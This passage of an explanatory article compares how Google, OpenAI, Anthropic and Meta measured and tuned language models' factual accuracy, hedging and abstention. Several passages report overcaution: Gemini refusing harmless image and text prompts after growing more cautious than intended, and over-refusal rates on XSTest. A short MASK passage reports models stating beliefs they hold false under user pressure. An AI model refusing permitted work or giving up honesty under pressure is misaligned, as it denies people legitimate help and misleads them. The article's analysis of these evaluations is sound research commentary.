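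Kirichenko and colleagues nevertheless focus on recall, because they found that precision was generally high. A small Llama model judges whether each response is an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to detect large differences between models but not small ones. The disagreement with human labels also shows how much an automatic hedging score can depend on the judge, and Google did not describe its judge.

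Recall ranged from almost perfect on one dataset of unknowable questions to almost zero on a dataset of medical questions. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models that other developers had tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were based on. Their reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but their answers often don't indicate that a problem has no solution.

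Gemini 1.5 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the comparison, ranked fairly high, but its average was close to those of much smaller models. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved recall with little loss of precision, so some of the failures reflect a model's default behavior rather than a fixed limit.

### AA-Omniscience

AbstentionBench mostly covers questions that no model could answer properly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead covers facts that a model may not know, using 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They give the models no tools and tell them to answer only if they are confident.

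The main score is the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, p the number of partially correct ones, and a the number of questions the model declined to answer. A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. With a false hedge, the model misses a point it could have earned.

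The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't get fully right. Google's inaccuracy rate instead divides by all responses. The table uses results from November 2025. The shares of wrong answers, Claude 4.1 Opus's hallucination rate and every other model's index value are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

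| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| A model that declines everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku scored higher than GPT-5 with fewer than half as many correct answers, because it declined far more often. The last row shows a problem with the index. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. Even the most cautious real model attempted 42 percent of the questions, but the example shows that correct answers still need to be reported separately when an index penalizes errors.

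The September 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the ten most accurate models, but it had a high hallucination rate, and Jackson and colleagues use it as an example of a knowledgeable but unreliable model. They also used a version of the same model to grade all the models' answers, because its grades agreed best with human ones. These results predate Google's 2026 models. They also can't show whether hedging by Google's models improved after Gemini 1.0, because the 69.3 percent figure came from a different set of questions and didn't count false hedges.

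## Separate models for the consumer app and for developers

The Gemini Apps and Gemini API models start from the same pre-trained models, but Google says it tuned them separately because of "the varied requirements of our downstream applications". The main text of the December report does not distinguish between the two. The Apps models run Google's assistant, which used Pro in its standard version, Gemini, and Ultra in Gemini Advanced. The API models have to support both chat and non-conversational uses.

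Suppose a shop uses a model to sort ten thousand customer emails into complaints, orders and questions. The shop's software needs one word for each email, and would break if the model added a friendly opening sentence. Someone chatting with the assistant may want that friendliness, and may refer back to something from five messages earlier. When the model is unsure, it can ask a chat user which order they mean, but the shop's software needs a fixed label for unclear emails.

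### What the families share and where they differ

Google put both families through the four stages described earlier and trained them on many kinds of instructions. Both also call tools by writing code. One block of code can call several tools, so a model planning a trip, for example, can look up flights and hotels together and then read both results.

| Matter | Gemini Apps models | Gemini API models |
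|---|---|---|
| Main use | Chat over several turns in Google's assistant | Chat and other uses in developers' products |
| Tools described | Google services such as Maps, YouTube and Workspace | Programming and search |
| Data for other languages | English data adapted to each culture | Data written by people, and machine translations of English data |
| Reported image tuning | SFT and RLHF | SFT |
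| Main evidence on coding and images | Raters' preferences | Benchmark scores |

To train the Apps models in other languages, Google localized English data, adapting it to the culture as well as the language. In its example, "president of the United States" becomes "prime minister of Japan" in Japanese. For the API models, Google experimented with examples that people wrote in other languages and with machine translations of English ones. It filtered out prompts that don't work in translation, such as a request for a word with one E, two As and one U. At least three raters then judged each translation, and Google kept it if most found it accurate.

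Localizing a question carries more risk of factual error than translating it, because the localized question needs a new answer. If a question about the American president is changed to ask about Japan's leader, the original name is wrong. A good translation of a true answer is still true, so a rater only has to compare the two texts. A new answer has to be fact-checked, and Google doesn't describe how it did so.

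To handle images, Google tuned the Apps models on a mixture of text and image examples. This did not make their text answers worse. On text prompts, raters judged a version of Apps Pro tuned on the mixture almost exactly even with one tuned only on text.

Google reports that, on image benchmarks, SFT raised the API version of Ultra from 77.9 to 80.3 percent on questions about infographics and left it at 80.8 percent on questions about charts. Google thinks the gains most likely came from answers closer in style to the reference answers. If so, Ultra may not have understood the images any better after tuning.

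Google evaluated one family mostly by raters' preferences and the other mostly by benchmarks, so its results don't show which was better at coding or understanding images.

### What Google measured in the app

Google tested how well the assistant followed instructions, using difficult prompts from an internal dataset. Such a prompt might ask for a 200-word letter in a formal tone that mentions a refund and ends with a question. Raters received a list of the instructions in each prompt and marked whether the response followed each one.

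| Model | Instructions followed | Responses that followed every instruction |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 after post-training | 59.5% | 25.5% |
| Gemini (with Pro) | 77.8% | 38.5% |
| Gemini Advanced (with Ultra) | 87.4% | 54.1% |

The last column is much lower because a response fails if it misses even one instruction. If Ultra has an 87.4 percent chance of following each instruction, independently of the others, it will follow all the instructions in a five-instruction prompt about 51 percent of the time and in a ten-instruction prompt about 26 percent of the time.

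Better pre-training may account for part of the gain, as in Google's December comparison with PaLM 2. The test also doesn't measure truth, since a letter can have the right length and tone and still include an invented refund amount. Some instructions do concern accuracy, such as "use only the attached report", and a model that follows these more often should do better at attribution. Google doesn't say how many of its test instructions were like this.

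For several other comparisons, Google used a side-by-side (SxS) score. Raters compare answers from two models, A and B, to the same prompt. Google converts each rating to a number between −1.5 and 1.5, which is positive when the rater prefers A's answer, and averages the numbers. On an internal set of coding prompts, Gemini with Pro scored 0.19 (±0.03) against the September 2023 version of Bard, which used PaLM 2. Gemini Advanced scored 0.13 (±0.02) against Gemini with Pro.

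The same score can correspond to different win rates, depending on how strong the raters' preferences were. A score of 0.19 would mean that Gemini won 56 percent of the comparisons if every rater had chosen the strongest possible rating, or 69 percent if every rater had expressed a milder preference worth 0.5.

Google also tested how much access to its own services helped models with tasks such as planning a trip or finding a video. Excluding ties, raters preferred the answers from models with this access 78 percent of the time. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, and it doesn't apply to ordinary questions because Google chose tasks that might benefit from these services.

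### Factuality figures for Gemini API Pro only

None of these tests counted false statements. In the revised report, Google gives results on its three factuality measures (the inaccuracy rate, AIS and hedging accuracy) only for Gemini API Pro. It published no comparable figures for any model it identified as an Apps model, or for Ultra in either family.

This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how reliable the assistant was. The standard version used a model with the same pre-training as the one in Google's table but different tuning. The model in Gemini Advanced differed in both tuning and size.

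The different tuning may have made the Apps models give confident but unfounded answers more often than API Pro if their raters rewarded fluent, complete replies, or less often if their tuning prompts included more factual questions.

Ultra's inaccuracy rate is just as hard to guess. Ultra scored highest in the Gemini family on a group of factuality benchmarks, which suggests that it had more factual knowledge than Pro. But the inaccuracy rate also depends on how often a model answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge, and tuning can change that without making the model larger.

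Google worked on factuality in the app, and the credits in the revised report list five co-leads whose areas included it. Google also collected feedback on Gemini Advanced from 120 people, including frequent users and "thought-leaders", with factuality as one focus. It asked outside groups to examine API Ultra for a range of risks, including factuality. Google published no error rates from any of this work.

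### The system around the model

Even exact figures for the Apps models would not give the assistant's error rate, because users see the output of a larger system. *An overview of the Gemini app*, by Google executives James Manyika and Sissie Hsiao, describes how that system produced a response. Google last updated the overview on 25 July 2024, so some details may not match how the app worked in its first months with Gemini 1.0.

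1. The tuned model drafts several responses to the prompt. It can draw on Google Search, on extensions that connect it to other Google services, and on files that Gemini Advanced users upload.
2. A safety check removes drafts that break Google's policies.
3. The system ranks the remaining drafts by quality and shows the user the best one or more.

Search creates new ways to make mistakes. According to Manyika and Hsiao, the model may send a poor query, misinterpret the results or use them badly in its answer.

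Ranking could also reduce errors. With GopherCite, choosing the best of many answers helped more than reinforcement learning did. But this only works if accurate answers rank higher, and the overview doesn't explain how Google measured quality. The safety check screens for harmful or offensive content, so an invented birth date would probably pass.

In its safety tests, Google tested the API models without filters to examine the models themselves, and tested Gemini Advanced with the filters that users would have. For factuality, it published results only from the tests of API models without filters.

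In the app, Google also told users to double-check responses for accuracy, and in its privacy notice it told them not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. Manyika and Hsiao describe a "double check" feature, which used Google Search to find pages that could help users assess a response. The web version, Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, has the same date but omits the sentence on this feature.

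Warnings leave the checking to users and don't make the model more accurate. The search feature could save some time, but users still had to judge whether the pages supported the answer.

Developers had to provide more of the protection themselves. For the API version of Ultra, Google supplied safety filters on by default, documentation on responsible use, and a way to report bad outputs. According to Ultra's model card, Gemini should not be used in a general-purpose service or specific application without a prior assessment of the safety and fairness concerns. A shop that used the model to answer customers, for example, would have to decide for itself whether to warn them about invented facts.

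### The flat-Earth web page

The flat-Earth request described earlier is the revised report's only detailed example of a change in how the assistant handled false claims. The user wanted a credible-looking landing page with good imagery.

The older Bard, based on PaLM 2, suggested a map of the flat Earth, a headline about debunking "the Myth of a Round Planet", and a paragraph describing the Earth as a disc surrounded by a wall of ice. It recommended the paragraph partly because "it uses scientific terms to make it seem more credible". It then advised the user to support the claims with evidence.

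Gemini with Pro called the request ethically questionable and recommended reliable sources such as NASA. In case the user wanted satire or fiction, it gave tips such as using humor and exaggerated language, but it didn't write any page.

The request most resembles Google's closed-book example of a speech in favor of renewable energy, because both prompts ask for persuasive writing. But it doesn't clearly match any of Google's three factuality behaviors. The prompt contains no source, the user isn't asking an unanswerable question, and the web page would present a false claim as fact, whereas people can reasonably disagree about energy policy. Google says its guidelines favor neutral answers based on "authoritative, consensus facts", or several perspectives where no consensus exists.

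Google labels Gemini's response "safer and more helpful". It is clearly more accurate, but whether it is more helpful depends on the user. A teacher preparing a lesson on misinformation might have found the page useful. The example also shows that Google's goals can conflict. Bard did what the user asked, so it would have scored well on the instruction-following test, while Gemini would have scored close to zero.

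The example is weak evidence about tuning. Google chose it, and the two systems differed in their pre-trained models as well as their tuning.

### The suspension of images of people

The assistant failed much more publicly in February 2024, soon after Google added a feature that generated images, including images of people. Gizmodo (2024) describes outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the assistant's apparent refusal to produce images of white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February that Google had paused the feature. Google had renamed Bard as Gemini two weeks earlier, on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

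The next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But he said the tuning didn't allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings.

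The model refused some harmless prompts for a different reason. Over time, it had become much more cautious than Google intended, and it misread those prompts as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that picture. He didn't explain why the model had become more cautious.

The episode has limited bearing on how Google tuned Gemini 1.0 to write accurate text, because the pictures came from Imagen 2, a separate image model. Raghavan also didn't say whether the tuning had changed Imagen 2, the chat model that handled the request, or some other part of the system, so his explanation doesn't show that the SFT and RLHF described in the revised report were at fault.

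It does show that Google released a feature whose tuning worked for some prompts and failed badly on others. The same can happen with text. For example, training MACAW only on questions with false premises made it reject some ordinary questions too.

Manyika and Hsiao give more direct evidence that the assistant sometimes declined text prompts it should have answered. They acknowledge that it could mistake a reasonable prompt for an inappropriate one. For example, it might answer a question about one side of an issue and decline the same question about the other, which could make it look biased. They don't say how often it made this mistake.

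## How OpenAI and Anthropic reported the same work

OpenAI also published a document on how accurate GPT-4 was and how it had tried to improve the model, in March 2023. Anthropic did the same for Claude 2 that July, Claude 2.1 in November and Claude 3 in March 2024. Their percentages can't be ranked against Google's, but OpenAI explained how it made the training data meant to improve accuracy, and Anthropic counted the questions its models declined to answer. Google disclosed neither.

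### Two kinds of hallucination in GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, a document about a model's risks and the developer's measures against them. The card, also available separately as the *GPT-4 System Card*, defines an open-domain hallucination as false information about the world that the model gives confidently, without reference to any particular text. A closed-domain hallucination is information the model makes up when the user has told it to use only a supplied text.

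These names are easy to confuse with Google's, because Google looked for *open-domain* hallucinations with *closed-book* questions. Closed-domain hallucinations are failures of attribution.

OpenAI's categories only partly match Google's. OpenAI's definition covers only confident statements, so a wrong date that follows "I'm not sure, but" might not count. Google's inaccuracy rate has no such exception. OpenAI also has no separate category for hedging, Google's third behavior. Under OpenAI's definitions, accepting a false premise and describing a tiger's eggs is an open-domain hallucination, while making up an answer that a supplied text doesn't contain is a closed-domain one.

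OpenAI warns that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users who find it reliable on familiar subjects start to trust it on unfamiliar ones. It is also concerned about hedging, because some of its early studies suggested that users may trust a model for seeming cautious, and GPT-4 didn't always recognize its own limits.

### Learning from flagged answers

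To reduce open-domain hallucinations, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual. It also collected additional labeled comparisons to train its reward models. For example, if a user flagged an answer that gave the wrong year for a town's founding, a labeler could compare it with an answer that gave the right year and mark the second one as better. OpenAI doesn't say whether its labelers looked up the facts.

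The flagged answers came from real use, so they covered questions people actually ask. But users can flag only the errors they notice, and few would notice the wrong founding year for a small town. The data therefore probably contained too few of the obscure errors that are most likely to mislead people.

### Answers that GPT-4 corrected itself

For closed-domain hallucinations, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce the comparisons:

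1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the answer, and lists all the hallucinations in the answer.
3. If it finds any, GPT-4 rewrites the answer without them.
4. GPT-4 checks the new answer in the same way. If it finds no hallucinations, OpenAI keeps the original and the new answer as a pair. Otherwise, the process repeats up to five times.

The pairs went into the reward model's training data. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, GPT-4 might write Summary B, which adds that the tower was the tallest structure in the world. The check should find that the source doesn't mention this, and the rewrite might look like Summary A. The reward model would then learn to prefer A to B.

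The method suits closed-domain errors because the prompt contains everything needed to check the answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a theoretical paper on why models invent facts, says there is no clear statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must occur, since a developer who can detect them can filter them out. With an open-domain question, GPT-4 would have to check its answer against the same memory that produced the error.

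The process also has weaknesses. GPT-4 might accept the claim about the tower's height because it learned in training that the claim is true. The check covers only hallucinations, so a rewrite that dropped a useful, supported sentence would still pass.

Gemini also revised its own answers for Google's safety data. Google turned the results into SFT examples, while OpenAI used each original answer and its revision as a comparison.

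### GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5

Both OpenAI documents report that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. The technical report also gives the 19-point gain as the improvement on nine internal factuality tests, where a score of 1 means that every answer agreed with an ideal human response.

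The number 29 also appears in a result unrelated to hallucinations. GPT-4 followed OpenAI's policies 29 percent more often when responding to sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice.

The share of errors removed by a 19-point gain depends on the starting score. If GPT-3.5 had scored 40 percent, the gain would remove about a third of its errors, but if it had scored 70 percent, the gain would remove almost two thirds. OpenAI charts the results of the factuality tests by topic but states no overall score for either model.

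The gains also don't show how well the two remedies worked, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed in their pre-training too. The choice of questions may have exaggerated the open-domain result. OpenAI built that test from real-world data flagged as not factual. If much of this data was ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI chose the questions partly because GPT-3.5 failed on them. For closed-domain errors, OpenAI used both people and GPT-4 as judges. GPT-4 had also checked the training data, so it could have missed the same kinds of errors both times.

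The results on TruthfulQA, the public test of common misconceptions, are better evidence that post-training mattered. OpenAI says its measures against hallucinations raised accuracy from 30 percent for "an earlier version", which it doesn't identify, to around 60 percent. The technical report adds that the pre-trained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test and that the large improvement came after RLHF.

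Post-training doesn't seem to have done this by adding knowledge. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after RLHF. TruthfulQA pairs each question with wrong answers that sound familiar, so a model can improve by choosing a fact it already knows over a popular saying. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-4 correctly answered that you can teach an old dog new tricks. In another, asked for the surname of a singer called Elvis who was an actor's son, it wrongly chose Presley instead of Perkins.

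OpenAI says in a footnote that it didn't check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the improvement could have come from training on them.

### Calibration before and after tuning

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 80 percent should be correct. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU. It recorded the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the four options, grouped the options by probability, and calculated what share of each group was correct.

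The pre-trained model was "highly calibrated", but post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Exam accuracy stayed about the same, so the tuned model apparently retained its knowledge, but its probabilities were a poorer guide to which answers were right.

This matters for hedging, because a model needs reliable probabilities to decide when to decline. Suppose a tuned model assigns a probability of 90 percent to each answer in a group, but only 70 percent of the answers are correct. Under the scoring proposed by Kalai and colleagues, with a threshold of 75 percent and a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the model would answer these questions and lose an average of 0.2 points on each, while a calibrated model would decline them and lose nothing.

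*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* argues that reducing hallucinations may require some loss of calibration. For example, a model that has never learned a person's birthday might reproduce the statistics of its training text by spreading its probability over all 365 days. The model would then be well calibrated, but any date it gave would almost certainly be wrong. To avoid the error, it has to depart from those statistics, for instance by saying "I don't know" more often than its training text did.

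GPT-4's results fit this argument but don't prove it. As the paper points out, OpenAI measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, while the theory concerns the text a model generates. OpenAI also made many changes in post-training, so something other than its work on hallucinations may have caused the loss of calibration.

### Claude 2.1 and the readiness to decline

Anthropic's previous technical report, on Claude 2, converted raters' preferences between models into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead means raters prefer the higher-scoring model 64 percent of the time. The scores don't show whether raters preferred a model because it knew more or because it admitted what it didn't know.

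Four months later, Anthropic made the more specific claim, in *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023), that the new model made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0. The announcement describes the test only as "a large set" of difficult questions, and the *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* gives the number as 150. With that many questions, a measured error rate of 40 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 percentage points on either side, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

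In the appendix, Anthropic divides honesty into three parts, and these are close to Google's three behaviors:

- Factual accuracy means recalling facts from memory, like Google's closed-book accuracy.
- Faithfulness to long documents corresponds to attribution.
- "Hallucinations" has a narrower meaning than usual. Anthropic's example is a model that summarizes a document when the user hasn't supplied one, which resembles Google's unanswerable prompts.

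The heading in the announcement, "2x Decrease in Hallucination Rates", uses "hallucination" in its ordinary, broader sense. The result under that heading comes from the factual accuracy test, so it doesn't measure how often Claude 2.1 summarized documents that didn't exist.

Anthropic scored wrong answers, such as "The fifth most populous city in Bolivia is Montero", separately from uncertain ones, such as "I'm not sure what the fifth most populous city in Bolivia is". It reported that Claude 2.1 was "significantly more likely to demur" than to give incorrect information. At least part of the drop in false statements therefore probably came from the model declining to answer more often.

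This comparison resembles Google's test of Gemini Pro with and without factuality tuning in that better pre-training probably doesn't explain the difference, since Anthropic says that Claude 2.1 was not a new base model. But neither document describes the tuning that produced the difference.

Anthropic reported that Claude 2.1 gave 30 percent fewer incorrect answers about long documents than its predecessor, and wrongly concluded that a document supported a claim only a quarter to a third as often. Anthropic warned in the appendix, but not in the announcement, that these evaluations were still in the early stages of development.

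Anthropic also tested Claude 2.1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions with passages from Wikipedia, after trying to remove the questions that Claude could answer from memory, so a correct answer is more likely to have come from the passages. The test doesn't measure whether the passages support every claim in a response, so it can't replace AIS.

### Correct, incorrect and unsure answers in Claude 3

In March 2024, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* explained more fully how the company classified answers. An answer is *correct* if it matches the reference answer and *incorrect* if it contradicts any part of it. It is *unsure* if the model says it does not know, answers no part of the question, and does not contradict the reference.

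Anthropic used three sets of questions, among others:

- 100Q Hard has 100 questions about obscure subjects, such as "Why is Berkeley Bowl called Berkeley Bowl?"
- Multi-factual has questions with several parts, such as when Harvey Mudd College was founded, who paid for it, and when classes began.
- Easy-Medium QA has about 60 questions, such as who created Esperanto and when. All of Anthropic's models got nearly all of them right, so the set served as a check that the models weren't declining too many easy questions.

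Google's hedging test apparently had no equivalent of the easy set. The easy set is a limited safeguard, though, because a model could answer every question in it and still decline many moderately difficult questions that it could have answered correctly.

The table compares Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the family, with Claude 2.1.

| Question set | Claude 2.1, correct | Claude 3 Opus, correct | Change in incorrect answers |
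|---|---|---|---|
| 100Q Hard | A little over half of Opus's score | 46.5% | "Significant decrease" |
| Multi-factual | 43.8% | 62.8% | About half as many |

Anthropic also counted correct answers, and these show that Opus didn't get its lower error rate mainly by declining to answer. On Multi-factual, Claude 2.1 answered 43.8 percent of questions correctly, so it can't have answered more than 56.2 percent incorrectly. Halving that maximum would remove 28.1 points of errors. Correct answers rose by 19 points, so more frequent declining could account for at most about 9 points of the fall. If Claude 2.1 answered fewer than 38 percent incorrectly, Opus declined less often than Claude 2.1.

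Google's inaccuracy rate doesn't allow this calculation, because Google didn't publish the share of correct answers alongside it.

Opus was a new model with different pre-training from Claude 2.1, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. Anthropic says only that it trained Claude 3 to make fewer claims "that it can identify are false", in addition to its general use of human feedback and Constitutional AI.

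The metric also doesn't quite match that aim. A model that repeats a false date it has learned may be unable to identify the date as false, but its answer still counts as incorrect. The definitions leave other cases unclear. If a response gave the founding year of Harvey Mudd College and admitted not knowing the rest, it wouldn't count as unsure, because it answered part of the question, or as incorrect, because it contradicted nothing. The metric could also miss an invented detail that the reference answer didn't cover.

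Anthropic acknowledges the related problem that a wrong answer with an explicit warning still counts as incorrect, even though a user may find it acceptable.

Anthropic measured refusals of harmless requests separately. On XSTest, a set of about 200 harmless prompts, Claude 2.1 refused 35.1 percent and Claude 3 Opus refused 9 percent. These refusals came from excessive caution about safety rather than a lack of knowledge.

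### The results side by side

The Google figures in this table come from the December report.

| Laboratory and model | Behavior targeted | Training method stated | Metric | Baseline | Result | Does it count abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini Pro | Accuracy without a source | SFT data made for the purpose, and RLHF | Inaccurate responses, judged by people | Gemini Pro without factuality tuning | 7.9% to 3.4% | No |
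| Google, Gemini Pro | Attribution | SFT data made for the purpose, and RLHF | AIS, judged by people | Gemini Pro without factuality tuning | 40.2% to 59.7% | No |
| Google, Gemini Pro | Hedging | SFT data made for the purpose, and RLHF | Correct hedges, scored automatically | Gemini Pro without factuality tuning | 0% to 69.3% | Correct hedges only |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Avoiding open-domain hallucinations | Flagged answers and labeled comparisons | Agreement with ideal answers | Latest GPT-3.5 | Up 19 points | Not separately |
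| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Avoiding closed-domain hallucinations | Comparisons made by GPT-4 | Score from GPT-4 and human judges | Latest GPT-3.5 | Up 29 points | Not separately |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Resisting misconceptions | Both hallucination remedies | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | "An earlier version" | About 30% to 60% | Not separately |
| Anthropic, Claude 2.1 | Accuracy from memory | None | False statements | Claude 2.0 | Half as many | Yes |
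| Anthropic, Claude 2.1 | Faithfulness to documents | None | Incorrect answers | Claude 2.0 | 30% fewer | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | Not making claims the model can identify as false | Training for this aim, without details | Correct answers on Multi-factual | Claude 2.1 | 43.8% to 62.8% | Yes |

Gemini Pro gained 19.5 points on attribution, GPT-4 gained 19 on open-domain hallucinations, and Claude 3 Opus gained 19 on Multi-factual. The similarity is a coincidence, because the tests measured different things. Gemini Pro produced more responses that a supplied text fully supported, GPT-4's answers agreed more often with ideal answers, and Opus recalled more sets of related facts.

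A model's score can depend heavily on how hard the questions are. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly all of Anthropic's easy questions correctly but fewer than half of the hard ones. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two companies' private tests is therefore very weak evidence of which model is more accurate.

How a company chooses questions also affects the size of the gain. Anthropic selected the 100Q Hard questions partly because Claude 2 models tended to give dubious or wrong answers to them. Almost any new model would have an advantage over Claude 2.1 on such a set, even if the two were equally accurate on ordinary questions.

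The baselines differ as well. Google compared two tuned versions of one model, while OpenAI compared GPT-4 with the previous generation.

Even with the same questions and baselines, the companies' scores would be hard to compare, because each company used a different mix of human and automatic graders, and stricter graders give lower scores.

Measuring gains in percentage points or as the share of errors removed can lead to opposite conclusions. OpenAI's larger gain was on closed-domain errors, which fits the argument that these are easier to remove. Google's results also fit when measured in percentage points, since attribution improved by 19.5 points and closed-book accuracy by 4.5. But tuning removed 57 percent of Gemini Pro's closed-book errors and only about a third of its attribution failures, which suggests the opposite.

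### Later system cards

Both companies have continued to use tests that separate wrong answers from missing ones, as OpenAI's SimpleQA does.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini shows that a newer model can be less reliable. According to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*, the hallucination rate on PersonQA, an OpenAI test, was 33 percent for o3 and 48 percent for o4-mini, compared with 16 percent for the older o1. These rates alone don't show whether o3 knew less than o1 or attempted more questions, and they don't describe the models that OpenAI offers in 2026.

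Anthropic still used 100Q Hard in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, the main measure was now a net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. Mythos Preview answered 60.1 percent of questions correctly, compared with 41 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. This is a relative increase of about 47 percent, though the summary describes it as "nearly doubling".

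Opus 4.6 also scored lower than the 46.5 percent that Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Opus two years earlier. Anthropic may have changed the questions or the grading, in which case the two scores aren't directly comparable, or the newer model may have declined to answer more often.

On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes its system cards, Anthropic (2026) describes a test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 41 subjects without online search. Graders marked each answer right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones, so it must have declined less often. When Anthropic weighed right answers against wrong ones, Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 but worse than the other Claude models in the test.

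The summary gives no percentages. By Google's inaccuracy rate alone, Sonnet 5.5 would look slightly worse than Sonnet 5.

Anthropic now tests honesty separately from knowledge. It uses a public test called MASK to check whether a model will say something it believes is false under pressure from a user or its instructions. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 stuck to its beliefs less often than Sonnet 5, although it did better on the factual questions.

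## How much each laboratory disclosed about its tuning

Meta described its tuning in much more detail than Google did. Its paper *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023), published five months before Google announced Gemini 1.0, gives the amount of tuning data, the formulas for training and combining the reward models, and results from successive rounds of tuning.

### Llama 2's recipe

Meta's Llama 2 paper describes Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. For supervised fine-tuning, Meta set aside millions of examples from public datasets because too many were poor or repetitive, and had contractors write new ones. It stopped at 27,540 after finding that tens of thousands of good examples were enough. Meta then compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's and found that the model's were often just as good, so it moved most of its annotation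 effort from writing answers to comparing them.

Meta's annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every SFT example. Each annotator wrote a prompt, saw two answers, chose the better one and said how much better it was. Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches so that the reward models kept training on answers like those from the latest chat model. Public datasets brought the total to 2,919,326 comparisons.

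Meta trained two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The loss is the standard one for comparisons, with an added margin m:

L = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m )

The margin is larger when the annotator saw a bigger difference between the answers. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 0.31 with a margin of 1, so training continues to push the two scores apart.

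Both reward models started from checkpoints of the chat model. Meta explained that a reward model whose knowledge differed from the chat model's might favor hallucinations.

To combine the two scores, Meta used a switch instead of a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = S(x, y) if the prompt carries a safety tag or S(x, y) < 0.15

R(x, y) = H(x, y) otherwise

Here S is the safety score and H is the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.95 and a safety score of 0.10 gets a reward of 0.10. If its safety score rises to 0.50 on an untagged prompt, the reward is 0.95. In Meta's test, 89 percent of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55 percent of all unsafe answers fell below it.

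Meta's rule has no term for accuracy. In the earlier example of the obscure person's birth year, the confident answer with an invented year scored 0.9 for helpfulness, and the admission of ignorance scored 0.4. Both were safe, so the rule would give the invented year the higher reward. Accuracy could affect the reward only if the annotators noticed errors and marked those answers as less helpful.

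### Five rounds of tuning

Meta ran five rounds of RLHF, labeled V1 to V5, and used only rejection sampling through V4. The largest model generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the chat model on the best answer to each. Meta also trained the smaller models on the largest model's answers.

After that, Meta added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small steps toward answers with higher rewards. Its objective includes the penalty described earlier for drifting from the starting model. Meta published the size of that penalty, β, which was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

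The paper also reports that Meta made a mistake with V3 by training only on the best answers from the previous round, which made the model worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta fixed this by bringing back the best answers from earlier rounds. Other developers can learn from this, but neither version of Google's report gives a comparable account of a failed round of Gemini's tuning.

Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with OpenAI's ChatGPT using its own reward models, which it had trained Llama 2-Chat to score highly on. By that measure, Llama 2-Chat won more than half of the comparisons on both helpfulness and safety from V3 onward. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final model's lead was smaller, but it still won more than 60 percent of the time. Human raters saw almost no difference in helpfulness. Across more than 4,000 prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36 percent of the comparisons, tied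 31.5 percent and lost 32.5 percent.

### Truthfulness in Llama 2

Meta asked its SFT writers for answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. It tested the tuned models on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and reported the share of answers that were both truthful and informative.

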